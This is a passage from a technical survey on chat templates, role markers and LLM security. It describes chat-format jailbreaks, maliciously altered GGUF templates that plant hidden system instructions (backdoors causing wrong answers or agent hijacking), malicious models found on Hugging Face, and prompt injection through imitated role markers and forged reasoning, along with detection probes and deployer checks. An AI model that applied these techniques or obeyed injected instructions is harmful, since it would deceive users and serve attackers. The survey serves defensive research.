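Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, tested how a model's refusals change when a user deliberately alters the chat format. They sent 520 harmful requests to models from 2023 and 2024 and had another model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether the replies were harmful. For four open-weight models, the table shows the percentage of each model's replies that were judged harmful.

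| Format of the request | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 3.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No markers at all | 40.4 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 50.0 |
| ChatML | 37.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Vicuna's | same as its own | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Removing the markers greatly weakened refusals in all four models. Replacing them with another model's format weakened refusals much less, except in Vicuna, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies than with its own format. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over between templates. The models perhaps need some sign that the text is a chat, and the exact sign matters less. Without one, they may continue the text instead of replying to it.

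If accidental faults work the same way, a server that loses the template is more dangerous than one that falls back to ChatML. But refusing a plainly harmful request is easier than ranking two harmless instructions by their source, because a model can recognize the harm from the wording alone but needs the role markers to rank the instructions. Good refusals under a foreign format therefore aren't evidence that the instruction hierarchy still works.

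Training on altered formats can make refusals more robust. After 5 rounds, Vicuna still gave harmful replies in 33.3% of cases with ChatML. After 20 rounds, it gave none, either with ChatML or without markers, but its score on a test of general chat ability fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

There is less evidence about accidental mismatches. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) varied by 8.9 points between engines for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. Both Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra BOS token for this model. The engines also differed in other ways, such as Ollama's default penalty for repeated words, which by itself lowered this model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points. The extra token may have contributed to the difference in jailbreaks, but the comparison didn't isolate its effect.

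### Comparing token ids

vLLM's post on Kimi K2 recommends looking at the token ids to find the most subtle faults. A developer can encode the same conversation with the server and with a reference encoder, usually the model's own tokenizer and template, then find the first position where the ids differ. vLLM's interface can return the ids it used.

The position of a mismatch between the training and serving token ids usually points to its cause. An extra id at the start is probably a second BOS token, and missing ids at the end suggest that the tokens opening the assistant's turn were never added. If several ordinary ids replace each reserved one, the server is using another model's template or no template.

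The conversations have to include unusual cases. Kimi's list fault appeared only when the history contained a tool call without text, so a test with a single question and answer would have missed it. The comparison is also worth running after each step, because Ollama changed the prompt even after Pape and colleagues had applied the right template themselves.

Training data should also be checked for which tokens count towards the loss. Printing these tokens for a few examples would reveal whether the EOS token is ignored. It would also show whether user messages are among the targets, as in AuditBench, if the sample is large enough to include some.

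Customers of a hosting company often can't see token ids. Some services report how many tokens a prompt contained, and a count one higher than the reference suggests an extra BOS token. Otherwise, customers have to compare the model's behaviour with a trusted copy's. Developers made a similar comparison with another framework in about half of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared providers of the same open-weight models in late 2025 and found large differences in speed, context length and support for standard interfaces. These measurements are weak evidence of whether a host formats prompts correctly. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests this more directly. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, and whether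 the calls have a valid form. This test exposed the Kimi faults in vLLM.

Moonshot has since extended the test to images, long answers and programming. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts. But the company traced many early complaints about poor scores to wrong sampling settings, so a bad result doesn't prove the format is wrong.

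*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a more general test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one response from the host and several from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the host's response among the others. If both run the same model in the same way, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. An uneven spread shows that something differs, which could be the format, the weights or the sampling settings.

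All of these comparisons work only if the reference is right. When Microsoft released Phi-4, its tokenizer configuration had the wrong EOS token, so a server that copied it would have passed despite the error. The later proposal was based on measuring which token the model was most likely to produce after a finished answer, which showed the EOS token it had learned. Anyone with access to the weights can do the same in a few minutes.

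## Checking the chat template that comes with a downloaded model

The faults in the previous section were accidents, and comparing token ids on a few well-chosen conversations would reveal most of them. Somebody can also alter a chat template on purpose, so that it renders nearly all prompts correctly but adds instructions to a few.

A chat template is a program that runs on every request, before the model reads anything, and it can add its own text alongside the role markers. Legitimate templates do this when they add a default system prompt. Anyone who alters a template can therefore insert text in the system position, at the top of the instruction hierarchy.

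The role markers in the resulting prompt are correct, with their reserved ids and the format used in training. Only the source of the text marked "system" is wrong, because that text comes from whoever last edited the file. More hierarchy training therefore can't help, and neither can Zhan and colleagues' source-aware encoder, which treats the template's own text as trusted.

### How templates travel

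People who run models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which hold the weights, tokenizer configuration and chat template together. Programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio load the template automatically. A model's developer typically publishes only the full-size weights, and other people compress them to fit on ordinary hardware and upload the result as a GGUF file. Any of these uploaders could change the template without otherwise changing the weights.

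*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. The files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so each template appeared in almost 600 files on average. In January, Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* counted about 2,600 distinct templates. If both counts used the same method, about six new templates appeared each day, few enough that a platform could probably have somebody read them all.

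Few people who download a model read its template. According to OWASP (2026), in the programme of a security conference, they instead take reassurance from a model description copied from the original, a viewer that displays the file's metadata, and a clean automatic scan. The viewer can also mislead, because a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one, as Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned when it first reported the problem in July 2025.

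### What an altered template can do

Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on eighteen models from seven families. Each template added hidden instructions to the system position under certain conditions and otherwise produced the same prompt as the original. In one experiment, the hidden instructions were to give wrong answers to factual questions. The researchers asked each model 500 questions with the original and the altered template, with and without the triggering condition.

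Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was active and stayed within about 2 points of the original when it was inactive. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Original template | Altered template, active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0 | 7.2 |
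| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.8 | 4.4 |

In every model generation that the researchers tested at several sizes, the larger model gave fewer correct answers under the altered template. This fits their view that models which follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, though they say their study doesn't establish the cause.

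Llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang each run whatever template comes with the file, and the choice of engine made little difference. With the altered template active, the three models tested on all four engines answered between 2% and 10% of the questions correctly.

The method also works on agents. Fogel and colleagues used AgentDojo, the benchmark from the encoder tests, and counted how often an agent carried out the attacker's task. When the altered template was active, agents did so in 60.9% of cases on Mistral-8B, 68.9% on gpt-oss-20b and 19.2% on Qwen3-8B. When it was inactive, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction. When the attack failed, the model had usually reasoned only about the user's task or run out of tokens before finishing its reasoning.

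A defence that marks off tool output as untrusted data had no measurable effect, because the instruction wasn't in the tool output. On a second benchmark, a defence that warns the model in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks with that defence in place.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, then removed them after the automatic scans flagged none. They show a screenshot of the completed scan for one of the files as evidence. The scans look for known malware and unsafe code in model files, and a template that only adds sentences to a prompt contains neither.

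### Templates that run code

Some malicious templates contain code that attacks the computer directly. In the Python version of Jinja, a template can reach the rest of Python unless the program running it prevents this. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, used Jinja without such protection, so loading a malicious model could let its author run commands on the user's machine.

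A sandbox fixes this by limiting a template to harmless operations such as loops and joining text. llama-cpp-python has been safe from this flaw since version 0.2.72. But in April 2026, CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates reports of software flaws, published a report of a nearly identical flaw in SGLang's reranking function. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from writing false instructions, because templates have to be able to write text. A program that has fixed CVE-2024-34359 is therefore still vulnerable to every attack in Fogel and colleagues' experiments. *Canary*, an audit of more than 130,000 templates from Hugging Face, found 20 that tried to run code and 4 that changed the model's behaviour without running any. At least one of the four came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

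### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

In January 2026, Hodgkinson surveyed roughly 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk in *Trust at Inference Time*. After removing duplicates, he found about 50 templates worth reading, none of them malicious. For a while, then, it was reasonable to think that nobody was using altered templates in real attacks.

Ten months later, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Loading one of the models did no harm by itself, but their templates tried to get the user or an agent to run harmful software. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, though Düzgün notes that fewer people may have been affected.

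Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), so these numbers work out at about one in 45,000. The true number could be higher, because a scan only finds the kinds of alterations it was written to detect.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days for violating its content policy. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found that one copy was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November.

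The platforms had known about the general problem for more than a year. Fogel and colleagues reported it to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face decided that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. It said it would make no immediate changes but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. When Fogel and colleagues finished their paper, neither company had committed to a fix.

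### What a deployer can check

LM Studio's answer leaves the checking to whoever runs the model. The easiest precaution is to follow the link to the model from the developer's website, as Cornelißen recommends, and to use the developer's GGUF file if there is one. A repository named after a well-known model may have no connection to that model's developer. If only third parties offer a GGUF version, it's worth finding out who they are, how long they have been active and how they made the file, none of which download counts show.

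Next, the deployer can compare the template with the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and lists every line that differs. It can run automatically and stop a model from going into production if the templates don't match. The comparison has to use the template inside the downloaded file, not the one on the repository's page. Hodgkinson suggests also comparing those two, since an unexplained difference is a warning sign.

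Testing the model is no substitute for reading its template. While an alteration to the template is inactive, the template still produces the correct prompt, so comparing token ids detects the alteration only if one of the test conversations activates it.

A difference from the original template doesn't prove bad intent. Unsloth's Phi-4 template differed from Microsoft's because Microsoft's was wrong. Organizations also add their own system prompts and safety rules. Fogel and colleagues wrote protective templates that remove role markers from user messages and label the remaining text as untrusted. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, these templates raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks by an average of about 12 percentage points across seven models.

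Because of such changes, Fogel and colleagues consider an exact comparison impractical for a whole platform, where it would raise too many false alarms. That seems less of a problem for a company that runs three or four models, because somebody there can read each changed line and ask why it is needed, especially if it adds words to the prompt. Checking is harder when a model has no official Jinja template, as with DeepSeek's 0813 release. The deployer then has to read the whole third-party template and check it against the developer's Python scripts.

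Once a template has passed review, the deployer should make sure it doesn't change. Cornelißen advises recording the repository's version number and the file's SHA-256 hash, which changes if any part of the file does, and giving everyone on the team that exact file. Two of the five malicious models had clean templates when their account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, but the account replaced the templates on 26 November. A team that had kept the first version would have avoided the altered template, but not the malware, which was already in the file.

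A matching hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. But a match can identify a known bad file under a new name, which is how Cornelißen recognized the copy on Ollama.

Teams can also avoid using the embedded template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) advises them to give the inference engine a reviewed template as a separate file, which replaces the one in the GGUF file. This is probably the strongest protection a deployer can apply alone, because later changes to the embedded template have no effect. But the team then has to adopt any legitimate fixes itself, and a template that doesn't suit the model brings back the accidental faults.

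Automatic scanners can help with large collections. Düzgün's gguf-radar checks a file without running it and can rebuild it without hidden content, leaving the weights unchanged. Fogel and colleagues describe warning signs a scanner could look for, which they say would have exposed both altered files in their evaluation. But they expect a skilled attacker to disguise a template well enough to pass. Ordinary virus scans help less. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many models are larger.

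### Signing and provenance

These checks would be easier if a GGUF file came with a trustworthy record of its origin. Fogel and colleagues point to SLSA, a standard that uses cryptographic records to trace ordinary software from build to deployment. GGUF files circulate without signatures or any such record, so a deployer can't verify who last changed the template. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes a Model Artifact Trust Standard and calls for platforms to enforce signing.

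A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. The two accounts from November could have signed their files too. A useful signature would have to link the template to the model's developer. A signature on the developer's original files can't do this for a compressed copy, because compression changes the weights and therefore the file. But compression doesn't need to change the template, so developers could sign it separately, and an inference engine could then check it in any copy of the model. Unlike signatures on individual prompts, this would protect the program that assigns the roles.

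A template that a third party has repaired would fail such a check until the developer signed it. An engine would therefore need to let deployers approve a template themselves, and deployers would still have to read it first.

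## Testing whether the model tracks roles by their markers

The checks so far concern what the model receives. If they all pass, the template is the developer's own, every message has its markers, and any imitated marker arrives as ordinary subwords, so the token ids show which role every passage has. But the model may still infer roles in some other way, for instance from how a passage sounds. It could then give a user's authority to a tool result phrased like a user's request.

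### A simple rule that training may not produce

A model can find the source of a passage just by going back to the last genuine marker that opens a message and reading the role after it. In the weather conversation, the last opening marker before the Fahrenheit note is id 200006, followed by the name of the weather function. The note is therefore tool output, regardless of any role stated in its text.

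Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small transformer, with two layers and one attention head in each, can follow this rule. In the first layer, each token records whether the token before it is a genuine opening marker or an imitation. The second layer gives every earlier position j a score and reads the role almost entirely from the position with the highest one. Slightly simplified, the score is

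score(j) = κ·j + β·(role(j) + real(j) + η·fake(j)).

Here role(j) is 1 if token j is the word "user" or "tool", real(j) is 1 if it follows a genuine marker, and fake(j) is 1 if it follows an imitation. Each is 0 otherwise. A role word right after a genuine marker scores 2β, and the same word in the middle of a text scores β. The term κ·j is much smaller and gives the latest header the highest score.

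The parameter η sets how much the model counts an imitation of a role marker relative to a real one. If η is 0, the model ignores imitations and always finds the true role, but if η is 1, it counts them as much as real markers, and whoever writes the text can choose its role. When no training conversation contains an imitation, fake(j) is 0 everywhere and η drops out of the formula. The versions with η = 0 and η = 1 then compute the same numbers on every training example, so training does not favor the correct one.

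On most data, a model could identify roles without the markers. Users tend to write short requests, tools return structured records, and the system message comes first. Style and position therefore predict the role about as well as the markers do, except when a tool result reads like a user's message.

### Role probes built from neutral text

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used linear probes to detect the role a model infers for each token. These probes are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers the model computes for the token. A probe trained on ordinary chats could learn to recognize the style of user messages and ignore the markers. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped each passage five times, once in the markers of each role (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). The words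 were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only from how the markers changed the numbers computed for those words.

The first test of the probes used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With correct markers, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. Without any markers, the average was 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in a single user message, it was still 85%, and the probability of being user text was only 2%.

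For a larger test, they wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool markers. An agent faces roughly the same situation when it reads a web page with a request hidden in it. The table shows average probabilities in percent.

| Model | Registers as user, in user markers | Registers as user, in tool markers | Registers as tool, in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
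| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

For the system role, position mattered more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a properly marked system message at token 100. On gpt-oss-20b, that message registered as system text at about 5%, while unmarked text at the start came close to 100%.

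The evidence suggests that style usually outweighs the markers around a passage when the two disagree. Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that, to the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it. Changing the markers lowered the "user" probability in all four models, by 3 to 12 points. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, changing only the ids of forged markers had a large effect on some models, which couldn't happen if those models ignored markers. The probes had also seen only single messages in training, never a user message followed by a tool result.

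The inferred role predicts whether an attack works. Ye and colleagues added made-up reasoning, in the style of the model's own, to user messages with harmful requests. This attack worked in about 60% of cases on average across six OpenAI models, compared with at most 4% for standard jailbreaks. Rewriting the same argument in plain prose reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the made-up text registered as reasoning at 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten text.

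Another experiment tested an agent that summarizes web pages. The pages contained a fixed instruction to send a private file to an outside server, framed in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the instruction registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. The link remained strong in a regression that accounted for the role each framing claimed, with each extra 10 points of "user" probability going with about 1.8 times the odds of success. The regression included claimed role because framings that openly claimed to come from the user may simply have been better attacks. This doesn't prove that the inferred role causes the obedience, since a framing could affect both separately.

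### Asking the model who said what

Edelman and colleagues used a test that also works on some closed models. They give the model a finished conversation, pick a snippet that occurs in it only once, and ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They then compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The model only has to identify the source, so a wrong answer can't come from a refusal or a failed tool call.

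They ran this test under two conditions. In the misleading-content condition, they merged several consecutive messages from a real agent conversation into one message, with no markers between them. The middle part then reads like user or assistant text but belongs to a tool message, or the reverse. In the imitated-structure condition, they filled the messages with random web text, so that style did not indicate the role, and surrounded part of a message with imitated markers made of ordinary subwords.

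Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content but failed on imitated structure, while GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content than on imitated structure. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't reliably rank the models. Still, no model seems to have used the simple rule consistently.

To see how a model might come to rely on one cue or the other, Edelman and colleagues trained tiny transformers on an artificial language. Users and tools drew their words from different distributions, and the model had to reply differently to each. Training had three stages:

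1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no boundaries at all, and 10% had boundaries spelled in ordinary tokens.
2. Instruction tuning used special tokens for every boundary.
3. Adversarial training added messages whose words came from the wrong distribution, with the correct reply as the target.

After the second stage, the model answered clean conversations almost perfectly and ignored imitated markers, but it treated a tool message with a user's vocabulary as a user message. Its attention went mostly to the nearby words. The third stage fixed this weakness, and the model then used the latest role word at the start of a message, but it accepted both imitated and real markers. An attack that combined imitated markers with a user's vocabulary worked after both stages.

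The 10% of pretraining data with plain-text boundaries probably matters a lot here, because it taught the model to treat such boundaries as real. Including some of this data is reasonable, since web text does contain chat transcripts, but the 10% figure is a guess.

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content and another against imitated structure, and tested both on attacks left out of the training. The figures are the percentage of correct answers about who sent the message.

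| Test | Original | Trained on content | Trained on structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitations of other markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Training on either kind of attack worked perfectly against new attacks of that kind but barely helped against the other. A developer who trains a model to distrust instructions that merely sound official may therefore learn little about how it handles an imitated header. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on both kinds may make future models resist these attacks, but they doubt that adding more cases guarantees that a model will learn the simple rule, since it could again learn something that fails on the next variation.

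### Frontier models, with a control

Role tracking is harder to measure when a model acts as an agent. If an agent ignores an instruction in an email, it may have recognized the email as tool output, or it may have rejected the instruction because of its content and would have refused the user too. To separate these cases, Edelman and colleagues used a control in which the user asks for the attacker's task directly, after the agent has finished the user's first task. In the attack, the same task arrives inside a tool result that imitates both the markers and the style of a user's message.

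For each model, they sampled over a hundred pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's workspace set, which includes email and calendar tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Model | The tool result asks | The user asks | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96 |
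| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63 |

Opus 5 complied with imitated user requests in 29.7% of cases and with real ones in 28.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The fairly low rate for imitations doesn't show that it resisted them, since it refused many of these tasks no matter who asked. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were somewhat better at telling a tool result from a user.

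Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test in which the user's and the attacker's tasks come from the same pool of everyday requests, such as adding a meeting to a calendar. The attack succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases on GPT-5.4, three Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who could put any characters into a tool result without the software changing them, although the imitated markers were ordinary subwords throughout. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes some characters. In that format, GPT-5.4 still obeyed the tool result 86.6% as often as the user, but the attack did not succeed on Opus 5. In JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping can therefore help, but switching from YAML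 to JSON was enough to undo its effect on Opus 5.

These numbers are compatible with the large benefit that Zhan and colleagues found from removing the reserved ids, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhan and colleagues held the forged text fixed to measure what the ids contribute, whereas Edelman and colleagues started without the ids and looked for text that still worked. When Zhan and colleagues also looked for such text, they regained most of the lost success, which fits the newer results well.

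The forged role differs too. Most of Zhan and colleagues' attacks imitated a system message, and on GLM-4.5 splitting the markers helped less when the attacks imitated a user instead. This is probably because a user's message has a more recognizable style, from which the model can infer the role without the marker. Separate encoding is still useful because it keeps a forged marker from getting the reserved id, which would make even a model with perfect role tracking misread the sequence. When the forged marker is split into subwords, the model can still tell that it is not a real one.

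Companies report much lower rates in their own tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded at average rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct user attacks, which OpenAI generated with a separate attacking model, succeeded against Sol in about 0.05% of cases. These figures don't cover later models such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested separately, or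 the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The low rates are good news for customers, but they don't show whether a model tracks roles by markers. A model that refuses because the request looks dangerous gets the same score as one that refuses because the request came from a web page. Ye and colleagues also make this distinction and suspect that current models mostly recognize known attacks. A control rate, as in Edelman and colleagues' tests, would help distinguish these two reasons for refusing.

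### Conflicts in which nobody forges anything

A model that reliably tracks roles should at least prioritize a real system message over a real user message. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested this with conflicting instructions that a program can check. In one example, the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of constraints and put each constraint in the system message in half the cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models from 2024 met a constraint.

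| Model | Constraint on its own | System's constraint, with the user contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 |
| Llama-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 |

Adding a sentence to the system message saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's score to 63.8%, the best result in the study.

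Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. Models followed the higher-standing source more often than they had followed the system message. The researchers take this as a sign that social hierarchies learned from ordinary text are stronger than chat roles, but the evidence is mixed. Each constraint was attributed to each source equally often, so a model that ignored the sources should score about 50%. With the chief executive and the intern, Qwen-7B scored 54.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32.4%. Only an appeal to what most experts recommend clearly raised the scores of all three models tested, to between 62.0% and 77.8%.

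Newer models do better with real roles. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-Mini scored 0.84 on conflicts between system and user before the hierarchy training described earlier, and 0.95 after it. The improvement over GPT-4o is probably large, but its exact size is unknown because the tests differ.

A system message differs from a user message in position as well as role. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the role by testing each pair of conflicting constraints in two versions, one with the constraints in separate system and user messages and one with both in the user's message. They took the share of cases in which the system's constraint won in the first version and subtracted the share in which the constraint placed first won in the second. A positive difference means that the system role adds authority.

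Three of the eight models had positive values: Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and the small Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19). Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models had negative values, down to −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system text in only 10% of conflicts. Gemma-3-27B was close to zero (+0.02), perhaps only because of its template, which has no system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn.

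The Llama models' negative values may come partly from putting the conflicting lines in separate messages, so they don't necessarily show distrust of the system role. Laddha and colleagues found that this separation alone changes which line models follow. Their 1,080 scenarios each contain a small task and up to five instructions that can't all be followed, such as different ways of capitalizing field names. Among replies that followed either of two conflicting lines, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23 to 63% did when they were in separate messages. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' comparison therefore also includes the loss of the first line's advantage. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama models, so it isn't clear how much of the −0.29 this loss explains.

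The first line's advantage also goes against Guo and colleagues' rule that the later of two instructions with the same rank should win. When mistral-common pastes a system prompt in front of a user's text, the model may therefore follow the prompt more often than the rule suggests, but only because of its position.

Laddha and colleagues put an operator's policy in the system message, or the developer message for gpt-oss, and a conflicting line in a later message. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6 to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. Counting replies that followed neither instruction lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%, but the larger model's result is still well above the roughly 30% of a Qwen model of similar size. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages over user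 messages, and this training seems to have had an effect.

Their most surprising result was that, in tool and file-writing tasks, a policy worked less well in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. The position of the tool definitions may explain this. All the templates they tested put these definitions in the system or developer turn, so the real policy sits beside them and the labelled copy comes after them. In formatting tasks, which have no such tools, no model showed the drop, and on gpt-oss the real role helped by 11 to 14 points. Agents do have tool definitions in their system messages, so the problem is real for them, but it may have little to do with the role itself.

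Anyone with access to a model can run a small version of this experiment before relying on a system prompt. They can send the same policy in its real role and as labelled text in a user message, each before and after a conflicting line, and count which line the model follows. If only the order changes the outcome, the role has little effect. Laddha and colleagues published their scenarios and scoring code as a Python package. Waiting for complaints is a poor alternative, because at most 2.92% of the decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged.

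### Comparing the inferred role with the true one

Software that serves a model always has access to the true role of every message. If it could also read the role the model infers, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model directly, in a user message that quoted part of a tool result and asked whether the user had sent it. Answers from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B revealed every attack in 1,000 conversations, with no false alarms in 1,000 clean ones. But asking requires extra computation, and an attacker can prepare for the question. When the injected text also included instructions on how to answer, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

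They then trained linear probes to judge whether each token belongs to a tool result. Each probe was trained on about 87,000 conversations with real markers and random words. As in Ye and colleagues' method, the content gave no hint of the role, but the probe saw whole conversations with changing speakers. The software judges a tool result by the token that looks least like tool output, so an attacker can't hide a short passage in a long harmless page.

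At a setting with no false alarms, these probes caught more than 99% of the attacks, including all those that the model's own answers had gotten wrong. They outperformed the best of more than a hundred probes built on Ye and colleagues' method, as well as probes trained on actual injections. The test counted only attacks that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight runs, since the others do no harm.

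The test produced no false alarms in about 2,150 clean runs, but the true rate could still be roughly one in 700, and a busy agent would soon complete that many runs. The results also cover only two models. The main limit is that a role probe can't catch an injection that works without changing the role the model infers, such as when the model correctly identifies text as an email but follows the instructions in it anyway.

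*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by two employees of the security company Operant AI, reports much less favourable results. Gupta and Tembey tested five ways of reading a model's internal state on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

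| What the method reads | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful ones | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inferred role | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| attention to the outside text | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.887 |
| signs of having met an injection | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.683 | 0.855 |
| signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.935 | 0.821 |
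| concepts related to attacks | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.711 | 0.519 |

Gupta and Tembey's role probe came last on Qwen and second on Gemma. They adapted Ye and colleagues' method, rather than using the probe Edelman and colleagues built, and measured how much the outside text resembles a system message. That text sat in the user's message under a plain heading, so no marker separated it from the real task. Many of the attacks also didn't imitate another role.

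On both models, the role probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed attacks from them, as expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. The last two methods in the table were better at separating failed attacks. They mostly detect that an attack is present, and a model may also detect an obvious attack and refuse it. An operator could reasonably combine the two types, using one of those methods to flag suspicious pages and the role probe to stop an agent that is about to obey them.

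A signal inside the model also doesn't mean that the model will act on it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, before the first word of the reply, whether the system or the user would win. Their balanced accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.80 when using only the type of conflict and its wording. The model still followed the user nearly every time. Pushing its internal state in a suitable direction made it obey the system 53% of the time instead of 13% on four kinds of conflict, but the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate only to 16%.

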